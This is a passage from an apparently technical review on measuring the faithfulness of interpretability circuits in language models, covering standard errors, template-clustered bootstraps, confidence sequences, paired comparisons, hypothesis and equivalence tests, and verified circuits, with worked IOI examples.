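Prompts where the full model's logit difference is near zero also add little to the standard error. In the earlier five-prompt example, the prompt with a ratio of 1,100% has a residual of only one logit. The formula gives a standard error of 8 percentage points for the ratio of means, compared with 202 for the mean of ratios on the same data. Five prompts are too few to trust either figure, but the gap is another reason to average before dividing.

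Now take a more realistic test set of 200 prompts, on which the model's average logit difference is 4, the circuit scores 0.87, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.2 logits. If the prompts are independent,

1.2 / (4 × √200) = 0.021

The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 91%.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives the same answer without a formula. It treats the test set as the population and draws new test sets from it.

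1. Save the model's and the circuit's logit difference for every prompt, and the empty circuit's if the score uses a baseline.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep each prompt's numbers together.
3. Calculate the score on this new set, averaging first and then dividing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
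5. The standard deviation of the resulting scores is the standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

None of this requires running the model again. Evan Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, and recommends it only for a complicated estimator or sampling scheme. A ratio of means is simple enough for the formula, and with a few hundred independent prompts the formula and the bootstrap should give nearly the same error bars. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a convenient formula, such as the median ratio or the 95th percentile of the absolute gap.

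### Prompts that share a template

Both calculations assumed independent prompts. Suppose instead that the 200 prompts come from 20 templates, ten from each. If the circuit does badly on one prompt from a template, it will probably do badly on the other nine, because they have the same wording. The ten prompts then contain less information than ten prompts with different wordings.

The within-template correlation measures how much less. It is the correlation between the residuals of two prompts from the same template, or equivalently the share of the residuals' variance that lies between templates. With m prompts per template and a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

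design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·r

A correlation of 0.3 gives 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, which raises it from 2.1 to 4.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 95%. The 200 prompts give only as much precision as 200 / 3.7, or about 54, independent ones. The interval should be slightly wider still, because the variation between templates is estimated from only 20 templates. Multiplying the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96 allows for this.

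Extra prompts from the same templates then help very little:

| Test set | Prompts | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 10 prompts each | 200 | 54 | 4.1 points |
| 20 templates, 20 prompts each | 400 | 60 | 3.9 points |
| 20 templates, 1,000 prompts each | 20,000 | 67 | 3.7 points |
| 40 templates, 10 prompts each | 400 | 108 | 2.9 points |
| 200 templates, 1 prompt each | 200 | 200 | 2.1 points |

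Wang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI prompts came from 15 templates. With the residuals and correlation assumed here, the formula for independent prompts would give a standard error below 0.1 points for a sample of that size. The true standard error would be 4.2 points, about the same as for 50 independent prompts.

An ordinary bootstrap has the same flaw as the independence formula. When it draws 200 single prompts, the chance that a given template is left out is less than one in 25,000. Every new test set therefore contains nearly the same mixture of templates, and the scores don't reflect the chance involved in which 20 templates were chosen. The remedy is to change step 2 to draw 20 templates with replacement and take all ten prompts from each one drawn. A given template is now missing from about 36% of the new test sets, and the scores vary as they would if the researcher had started with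 other templates. Prompts within the templates don't need to be resampled as well, because the differences between the template totals already include that source of chance. Evan Miller likewise advises anyone who estimates a variance from part of a test to draw whole groups of related questions.

He also gives a formula for clustered standard errors. Applied to residuals, it sums them within each template, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by n·ḡ. In the example, independent residuals would give a typical template total of 3.8 logits. With a correlation of 0.3, fewer of them cancel and the typical total is 7.3, which leads to the same 4.1 points. Any software that calculates clustered standard errors for an average will do this if given the residuals divided by ḡ. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that compares language models and builds on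 Evan Miller's methods.

The adjustment can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Evan Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of about 9. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The correlation of 0.3 in the circuit example is an assumption, and researchers should estimate the real value from their data. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores consistently higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence than when it comes second, which is some evidence that sentence structure matters.

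Prompts may also form groups because they share a pair of names, or because several clean prompts have the same corrupted partner, as in most of the worst Docstring pairs. Resampling whole templates accounts for these groups if each lies within one template. If they span several templates, the simplest solution is to generate a test set without the repetition.

For a claim about only these 20 sentence templates, the bootstrap should keep the templates fixed and resample ten prompts within each. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.8 points, slightly below the original 2.1, because differences between templates no longer count as sampling error. For a claim about the wider set of sentences the templates came from, the same 200 results give a standard error of 4.1 points.

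### Noise floors on real circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured sampling error for dozens of circuits. They built 32 dataset variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 others for testing it. The tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion, in which the model continues a list of names that has already appeared. A typical entity-binding prompt is "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the". Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges ranked by EAP-IG, a fast gradient-based estimate of each edge's importance. They used the baseline-corrected score.

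For each circuit, they drew two independent bootstrap samples of its 200 test prompts, scored the circuit on each, and calculated the difference between the scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the absolute differences as the noise floor. If only the sample of prompts changed, two scores of the same circuit would differ by less than the noise floor 95% of the time.

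The noise floor for the difference between two independent scores is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard errors. This is because the difference has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, and 95% of normally distributed differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The last column below gives the noise floor for each standard error.

| Task and model | Noise floors, in points | Median | Median as a standard error |
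|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 3.1–9.6 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0–4.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4–7.7 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Sequence completion, GPT-2 small | 3.1–5.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Sequence completion, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8–4.7 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Sequence completion, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0–7.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3–3.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Entity binding, Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3–12.9 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
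| Entity binding, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5–21.9 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

The median over all 49 floors is 5.6 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.0 points. The hypothetical test set above, with its standard error of 2.1 points for independent prompts, is therefore typical of a 200-prompt test. Such a test is too imprecise to justify reporting a score to a tenth of a percentage point, or preferring a circuit with 89% to one with 86% when each was tested on its own prompts. The list of floors is incomplete, since it includes only three of the 17 entity-binding variants that Rai and colleagues tested on Llama.

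Testing every circuit on 200 prompts gives very uneven precision across tasks. The median floor with 200 prompts is 5.6 points, but the worst entity-binding variant has a floor of 21.9 points and would need about 3,100 prompts to match the median. Halving the median floor would take 800 prompts, and reducing it to one point would take about 6,300.

One entity-binding variant, which identified two boxes by colour instead of by letter, had a floor of about 122 points on Qwen. The full model's score was almost the same as the empty circuit's, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero. The conversion to a standard error is not valid here because the ratio is far from normally distributed. Rai and colleagues excluded the variant from their comparisons. The model picked the right object on only 57% of these prompts, which suggests that it has little behaviour for a circuit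 to reproduce. More prompts would narrow the error bar, but choosing a task on which the model performs better would be more sensible.

The floors also leave out variation between templates. Rai and colleagues resampled individual prompts, and they say the IOI prompts for their two-person and three-person variants come from a fixed template. Their floors therefore show how much a score would change with other words in the same template, which is the narrower of the two claims discussed above.

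### Watching the score as it comes in

The standard error formula assumes that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. People often look at the score after 100 prompts, add more if it is disappointing, and stop once it looks good. This makes them more likely to stop when the score is high by chance, and a 95% interval calculated then contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

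Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence sequences for this situation. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that they all contain the true value. The researcher can then check the results at any time and stop for any reason. Asiaee calculated confidence sequences for five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The test ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's heads to their values from the clean run, and recorded what share of the clean prompt's effect came back.

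After 2,000 samples, the five circuits had average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. The simpler of two methods uses only the number of samples and the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, and it gave a margin of ±0.070. The same type of bound would give ±0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the margin. The second method also uses the observed variance and gave a margin of about ±0.005. With the second method, 357 samples were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95%, while the simpler method could not establish this with 2,000.

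These margins don't carry over directly to a ratio of means. The methods require bounded values, and logit differences are unbounded, so Asiaee calculated recovery for each prompt and clipped it to between 0 and 1. A circuit that overshoots on a prompt therefore gets a perfect score for that prompt. The intervals also assume independent samples, as the simple standard error does.

The test is also lenient. Each restored head has the value that the full model computed on the clean prompt, so the circuit never has to compute it. This probably explains why a circuit of three name-copying heads scores 0.964, nearly as much as one with 13. The narrow interval shows that the average is precise, but it doesn't show whether three heads adequately explain the task.

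For most circuit studies, it is easier to fix the number of prompts beforehand. GPT-2 small runs quickly enough that stopping early saves little time. Confidence sequences are more useful with large models, or when the researcher wants to keep sampling until the interval reaches a chosen width.

### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

If two circuits' scores each have a standard error of 2.1 points and come from separate sets of prompts, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points. A difference of 4 points is then well within the range of chance, so it doesn't establish which circuit is better.

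Usually both circuits run on the same prompts, and then much of the error cancels. A prompt on which circuit A recovers an unusually small share is often hard for circuit B too, so a test set with many such prompts lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. The formula for the paired standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2·r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is now the correlation between the two circuits' residuals across prompts. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.0 to 1.3 points. The same 4-point difference is now three standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be chance.

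In the paired bootstrap, each repetition scores both circuits on the same resampled set of prompts, or of whole templates, and saves the difference. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the saved differences form the interval. If it excludes zero, that is evidence that one circuit scores better than the other. Checking whether the circuits' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute because it ignores the correlation between their scores.

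Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a test needs. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the 5% significance level requires about 310 prompts with pairing and about 1,570 per circuit without it. Evan Miller calls the paired method a free reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable. However, the gain depends on a positive correlation between the two circuits' scores. If one circuit overshoots on prompts where the other falls short, the correlation can be negative, and the unpaired formula then underestimates the standard error of the difference.

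Rai and colleagues used their noise floors to decide whether a circuit found on one dataset variant does worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit. Both circuits ran on the same 200 prompts, but the floor comes from two independent resamples of one circuit's results. In the example above, a floor computed this way would be 5.9 points, while a paired test would detect differences of about 2.6 points. If the two circuits' residuals are positively correlated, as seems likely when both do the same task, the floor is too high, and the test is more likely to miss a real shortfall than to report a false one.

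When a researcher compares many circuits on one test set and reports the best, its score and the interval around it are probably too high, because the circuit won partly by happening to suit those prompts. Asiaee suggests making the intervals wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once, for example by dividing the permitted 5% error rate by the number of circuits. Alternatively, the researcher can score the winner again on fresh prompts.

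### What the error bar leaves out

So far this section has covered only uncertainty from the sample of test prompts. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of variance from sensitivity to the researcher's methods, which a bootstrap over prompts does not measure. Experiments by Miller and colleagues on the IOI circuit show how large that sensitivity can be.

For example, enlarging the reference set raises the score for prompts with either order of names. The original average, taken over about seven prompts per template, still contains traces of the names in those prompts. With only one reference prompt, mean ablation would be the same as resample ablation, which also gives this circuit lower scores. Small reference sets and resample ablation may therefore both lower the score because they leave random content in the replacement values.

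A bootstrap over test prompts cannot detect this error because every prompt from a template receives the same replacement values. If those values lower the score, they lower it in every bootstrap sample. The remedy is to draw several reference sets of the same size, score the circuit with each, and report the spread separately from the standard error. The next step is to enlarge the sets until the score stops rising. A score that is still rising underestimates what full mean ablation would give. Under resample ablation, the equivalent check is to pair the clean prompts with new corrupted ones.

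Three other choices change the score even with an unlimited reference set:

- **Heads or edges.** Ablating edges raises the score. Wang and colleagues specified which connections belong to the circuit but tested it by ablating heads.
- **Mean or resample ablation.** The drop under resampling is statistically significant for whole heads (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- **Word positions.** The circuit specifies the positions at which each head matters. Ignoring this and ablating the rest of the model at every position consistently lowers the score.

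The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with edges at specified positions, gives a median score well over 100%. The published 87% comes from a different combination. Even the wider interval in the worked example, 79% to 95%, would not include both scores. A larger test set would narrow the interval around each score and make the disagreement clearer.

Miller and colleagues found similar effects in two other circuits. When edges are ablated, the Docstring circuit performs much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Its discoverers originally tested it by resample-ablating whole heads, and Miller and colleagues point out that either edge test would have changed the discoverers' confidence in it. The Sports Players circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, retrieves which of three sports an athlete plays (football, baseball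 or basketball). Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and its activations push the model towards that wrong answer. The circuit has to overcome this push only under resample ablation.

A small model shows how the choice of ablation can change the task a circuit is tested on. Miller and colleagues studied a transformer that was compiled from a short program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character to an attention head. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because positions are the same in every string, so a circuit without the edge works perfectly. Zero ablation destroys the information,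 so the circuit needs the edge. Both results are right, because only zero ablation makes working out the positions part of the task.

Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, after replacing some of the internal values in both with values from another image. The two networks gave the same answer 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, and 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. The sampling error was a few points at most. Neither percentage means much without the replacement probability.

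Some errors do count as bias because the researcher has a definite target and the score misses it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size from the same search method, using KL divergence as the faithfulness measure. Under ordinary resample ablation, the circuit with the better faithfulness score performed worse on held-out prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. More test prompts might settle the near-ties among these pairs, but they can't correct a score that measures something other than the performance the researcher cares about.

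The settings should therefore be reported with the error bar. For the worked example, an adequate report would be "87% (standard error 4.1 points; 200 prompts from 20 templates; whole heads, mean ablation over 100 reference prompts per template, specified positions)". If the circuit's definition determines a setting, the test should use that setting, so a circuit defined by edges should be tested with edge ablation. Otherwise, the researcher can run the alternatives on the same 200 prompts. Two options for each of the three choices above give eight scores, and the paired bootstrap gives an error bar for the difference between any two.

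## Formal tests of a circuit claim

An error bar shows where a circuit's true score probably lies, but readers still have to decide whether that score is good enough. In a hypothesis test, researchers decide by a rule fixed in advance. They state a null hypothesis, such as "the circuit does the task as well as the model", and calculate the p-value, which is how often results at least as extreme as the observed ones would occur if the null hypothesis were true. They reject the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below a chosen error rate, usually 5%. At that threshold, they would reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

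Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues designed five such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six circuits. Two are hard-coded in transformers compiled from short programs. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of characters that are "x". The other four, which researchers discovered in trained models, are the IOI, greater-than and Docstring circuits and an induction circuit. A two-layer model uses the induction circuit to continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The tests used zero ablation for the induction circuit and resample ablation for the other three discovered circuits.

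### Three strict tests

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit matches the model. On each prompt, Shi and colleagues compare the circuit's task score with the model's, which for IOI means comparing two logit differences. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. The null hypothesis is

|P(circuit beats model) − 1/2| < 0.1

so the circuit may win between 40% and 60% of the time. The statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half. The p-value is the binomial probability of a distance at least that large if the true share were 60%, the edge of the permitted range.

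The induction circuit beat its model on 3% of inputs, greater-than on 7%, Docstring on 10% and IOI on 24%, so all four failed. The test counts how often a circuit beats its model, but not by how much. A circuit that falls 0.01 logits short on every prompt therefore fails, while one that overshoots by 3 logits on half the prompts and undershoots by 3 on the other half passes. The test also cannot handle a perfect copy. The hard-coded circuits tie with their models on every input, so they never win, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing without running the test.

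The independence test checks whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit. Shi and colleagues switch off the circuit and run the rest of the model, called the complement. The null hypothesis is that the complement's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's. They measure dependence between the two sets of scores with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which detects nonlinear as well as linear relationships. They then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the true pairing.

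The p-values were 0.669 for induction, 0.01 for IOI and Docstring, 0.000 for greater-than and 1.000 for the hard-coded circuits. Induction is therefore the only discovered circuit to pass. Its data come from only 40 text sequences, which may have made dependence harder to detect. Passing also doesn't show that the complement is unable to do the task. A complement that solved every prompt with a logit difference of exactly 3 would pass, because a constant is independent of everything.

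The minimality test checks whether the circuit needs all its edges. An edge's effect is the average absolute change in the circuit's score when the researcher removes it. To set a baseline for a negligible effect, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing for the task, and measure the effect of removing one of the new edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than, and 1,000 times for the other circuits. The null hypothesis is that the tested edge's effect exceeds those of more than 90% of these random edges. If a binomial test rejects this hypothesis, they consider the edge unnecessary. Because each additional edge tested raises the chance of a false positive, they divide the 5% error rate by the number of edges tested (a Bonferroni correction).

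The hard-coded and induction circuits passed, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and 50% of the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness by deleting the least important edges first. The Docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, but the appendix reports a failure, with fewer than half of the circuit's edges differing significantly from random ones.

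Testing one edge at a time can also mislead. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a three-part logic circuit in which removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing two particular parts together does not, because those two cancel each other. Conversely, when two edges have the same function, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, although the circuit needs one of them.

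### Weaker tests against random circuits

The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits instead of with an ideal. Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has a chosen number of edges.

In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits. Faithfulness is measured by the average squared gap between the circuit's score and the model's. The test statistic is the number of random circuits the candidate beats, and the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

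The partial necessity test works the same way with the circuit removed. The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of cases. The random circuits are the same size as the candidate and come either from its complement or from the whole model.

| Test | Hard-coded (2) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
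| Equivalence | Pass by design | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency: beats random circuits with this share of the model | – | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Partial necessity, against the complement | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

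(A caption in the paper says that ticks mark rejected null hypotheses in the three strict tests, but the appendix shows that they mark passes.)

Random circuits are a weak baseline, even when they contain 90% of the model. If a task depends on 100 edges and each has a 90% chance of being in the random circuit, the chance that all 100 are included is about 1 in 38,000, so nearly every random circuit lacks an edge the task needs. The test does show that the published circuits are better than arbitrary subgraphs. However, its error rate covers only the random choice of circuits. The prompts stay fixed, so a bootstrap over prompts is still necessary.

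The scale for partial necessity is a problem because, under resample ablation, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit, especially under resample ablation.

*Query Circuits* uses complements as an informal check on necessity, without a null hypothesis. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on its capped measure. Random circuits, which show what a useless circuit scores, scored about the same, so the complements' scores aren't evidence of leftover ability.

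### Equivalence margins

In all three strict tests, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so a circuit that should fail is more likely to pass when there is little data. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 25% of prompts, much as the IOI circuit does. The equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.13 for 5 wins in 20 prompts, so the circuit passes, but a p-value of 0.001 for 25 wins in 100, so it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

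No discovered circuit matches its model perfectly, so with enough prompts, any test of exact equality will reject every circuit, even those whose shortfall is too small to matter. The equivalence test avoids this problem by allowing a tolerance of 0.1, but a circuit can still pass it because there is too little data to reject it.

The usual remedy for both problems is an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference from the model that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true score lies outside this margin, and the circuit passes only if the data reject it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a score that is too low and one to rule out a score that is too high. Rejecting both null hypotheses at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

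Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 97% and the margin is 10 points, so any true score from 90% to 110% counts as a match. As in the earlier example, the model's average logit difference is 4, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.2 logits and the prompts are independent.

| Prompts | Standard error | Test of "faithfulness is exactly 100%" | 90% interval | Within 10 points? | Tightest margin |
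|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | Not rejected (p = 0.65) | 86–108% | Not shown | 14.0 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | Not rejected (p = 0.16) | 93.5–100.5% | Yes | 6.5 points |
| 20,000 | 0.2 points | Rejected (p < 0.001) | 96.7–97.3% | Yes | 3.3 points |

An ordinary significance test passes a circuit unless it detects a difference from the full model, so a circuit can pass because there is little data and fail once there is enough to detect even a trivial difference. If the test instead requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a set margin, more data makes it easier for a good circuit to pass.

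The last column shows the smallest margin at which the circuit would pass, which is the distance of its score from 100% plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives this figure instead of choosing a margin. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an effect to be statistically significant even if it was far too small to matter. Reporting the smallest margin also removes the temptation to choose one after seeing the result. Readers can compare a margin of 6.5 points with whatever difference matters to them.

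A margin on the average score does not rule out errors that cancel. To catch these, the researcher can apply the same reasoning to the average absolute gap between circuit and model, which needs only a single one-sided test against an upper limit.

### Repeated looks and the best of many circuits

All these error rates hold only if the researcher tests the data once. A researcher who tests a true null hypothesis at ten equally spaced points during data collection, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, will reject it about 19% of the time. The probability of a false rejection approaches 100% as the number of tests grows, because random fluctuations eventually push the result past any fixed number of standard errors.

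When many circuits are tried, the best measured score tends to overstate that circuit's true score. Suppose 20 circuits all have a true score of 87%, and each is measured independently with a standard error of 2.1 points. The highest measured score will be about 91% on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 ordinary 95% intervals misses 87%. A Bonferroni correction widens each interval from ±4.1 to ±6.3 points, so that all 20 contain the true score with a probability of at least 95%. Circuits scored on the same prompts tend to have correlated errors, which reduces the problem and makes the corrected intervals wider than necessary.

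Comparing a circuit with random circuits doesn't account for this selection, because the best of many candidates will tend to beat a random circuit even when the data contain no real effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) proposes a fairer test for small sets of attention heads. Its null hypothesis is that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. The test repeats the entire selection procedure under this hypothesis and checks whether the real result is unusual among the winners. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that selection alone is an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the chosen heads are the smallest set or the only one that works.

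### Bounds that survive repeated looks

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, gives confidence sequences, the intervals from the last section that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The researcher first states the target, which is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a specified distribution of prompts and interventions.

The simpler construction divides the permitted error rate δ among all possible sample sizes. The margin after n samples is

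√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The δₙ add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong is at most δ. This makes each interval very conservative. With δ = 5%, the allowed chance of error at the 2,000th sample is about 8 in a billion.

The more efficient construction uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Once the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the researcher rules out m. The values that remain form a 95% interval. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ sets the size and direction of the bet and is chosen using only earlier results.

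Asiaee limits λ to between −1/2 and 1/2. If a circuit scores about 0.97 on every prompt, the largest bet against an average of 0.90 multiplies the money by 1.035 with each sample and reaches 20 dollars after 88 samples. The actual number is slightly higher because the gambler starts with a bet of zero and has to learn from the results. The table shows how many samples each construction needed to establish that a score was at least 0.90 or 0.95. The first row is for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with half of the 512 units in one layer removed. The test replaced 10% of the remaining values in that layer with values from another image.

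| What Asiaee tested | Average score | At least 0.90: simple / betting | At least 0.95: simple / betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed digit network | 0.990 | 1,141 / 64 | 6,888 / 252 |
| IOI, 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 / 102 | over 2,000 / 357 |
| IOI, 7 heads | 0.959 | over 2,000 / 118 | over 2,000 / 1,545 |

The number of samples needed rises steeply as the average score approaches the threshold. The 7-head circuit scores only 0.013 below the 13-head one, but showing that it meets the 0.95 threshold takes more than four times as many samples.

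Asiaee also checked that the intervals remain valid when results are examined repeatedly during sampling. Each of 500 runs on the digit network checked the results after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs. The simpler intervals contained it in every run, which confirms that they are wider than necessary.

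The method also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Each intervention is drawn from a mixture of the target distribution and a second distribution aimed at failures. Interventions that the mixture oversamples are given less weight, so the estimate still applies to the target distribution. This saved no samples in Asiaee's main comparison. Showing that a poor compressed network scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 samples with ordinary sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from past failures. Showing that a better network scored at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the learned sampler. Each median comes from only five runs.

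Adaptive sampling is even less useful to a researcher with one finished circuit. The proof allows the choice of intervention to depend on earlier results, but it assumes that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A fixed circuit has only one intervention to test, so there is no choice to adapt. The guarantee would have to be extended to cover a researcher who seeks out difficult prompts.

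### Guarantees for the worst case

If every score lies between 0 and 1, even a precisely estimated average of 0.972 is compatible with complete failure on 2.8% of prompts. Hadad and colleagues instead look for circuits that provably agree with the model on every input in a specified region. They use a neural network verifier, which is software that calculates bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance.

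Hadad and colleagues used small regions, which covered three images per circuit and slight changes to every input value. The tolerance was 2 logits on the correct answer for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and 5 logits for traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth network, TaxiNet, predicts a number for steering an aircraft on the ground and had a tolerance of 0.92 output units.

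The comparison was between two searches that remove components one at a time and replace them with zeros. The ordinary search checks the tolerance only on the three images, while the verified search checks it over the whole region.

| Network | Components | Permitted change | Ordinary: size, share robust | Verified: size, share robust | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | ±0.01 | 12.6, 19.2% | 15.8, 100% | 10 minutes |
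| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | ±0.015 | 16.5, 46.5% | 19.2, 100% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | ±0.001 | 28.9, 27.6% | 29.6, 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | ±0.005 | 5.8, 9.5% | 6.8, 100% | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but the search takes minutes instead of less than a second. The 100% is true by construction, since the verified search removes a component only if the guarantee still holds. The low figures for the ordinary search show that three images are too few to establish agreement even on images very close to them. A search that sampled many nearby images would probably do better. The figures also depend on the criterion. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the MNIST circuits to keep at least half of the model's lead for its top answer over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust.

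Circuits verified over larger regions soon become uninformative because they keep nearly all the neurons. With a permitted change of ±0.05 on MNIST, the verified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and none of the ordinary circuits was robust.

A second kind of guarantee covers the choice of replacement activations. It requires the circuit to stay faithful on the three fixed images when the components outside it take any set of values they could have on inputs from the region. Circuits found with mean ablation met this requirement in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network. The requirement tests the worst case of the sensitivity to reference sets that Miller and colleagues measured in the IOI circuit.

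Neither guarantee extends to new templates. A certified region contains only slight variations of particular inputs, and a new template changes the input more than that. Changing one word replaces its whole input vector, and a different sentence structure also changes the number and order of the vectors. Almost every point in a small region around one prompt's input vectors would therefore correspond to no sentence. One GPT-2 small circuit that Rai and colleagues found on two-person IOI prompts scored 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. Certificates around individual sentences would not cover that change.

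Exact verification is also hard to scale. It is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear parts, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Hadad and colleagues limited this part of the verifier's work to 45 seconds per query and left some cases undecided. Their largest network had 72 candidate components, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. For language models, a worst-case claim about a circuit therefore still depends on searching for failures, and a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

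## Changing the prompt template or the dataset variant

A natural way to look for failures is to reword the prompts while keeping the task the same. A circuit that scores 0.9 on one template may score 0.3 on another, and an error bar calculated on the first template doesn't measure this variation. Such a drop is harder to explain than to find, because the circuit may lack edges that the model needs for the new prompts, the model may do the task less well on them, or it may solve them with a different mechanism.

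### Early signs in the IOI circuit

Some of Wang and colleagues' IOI prompts name the indirect object first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call this order ABBA, where A is the indirect object and B is the repeated name. The other prompts use the order BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the published circuit scores higher on BABA prompts.

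In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts that should make it fail. The published algorithm removes the name that occurs twice. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, so both names occur twice, and their TripleIO prompts mention it three times. The circuit scored 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO.

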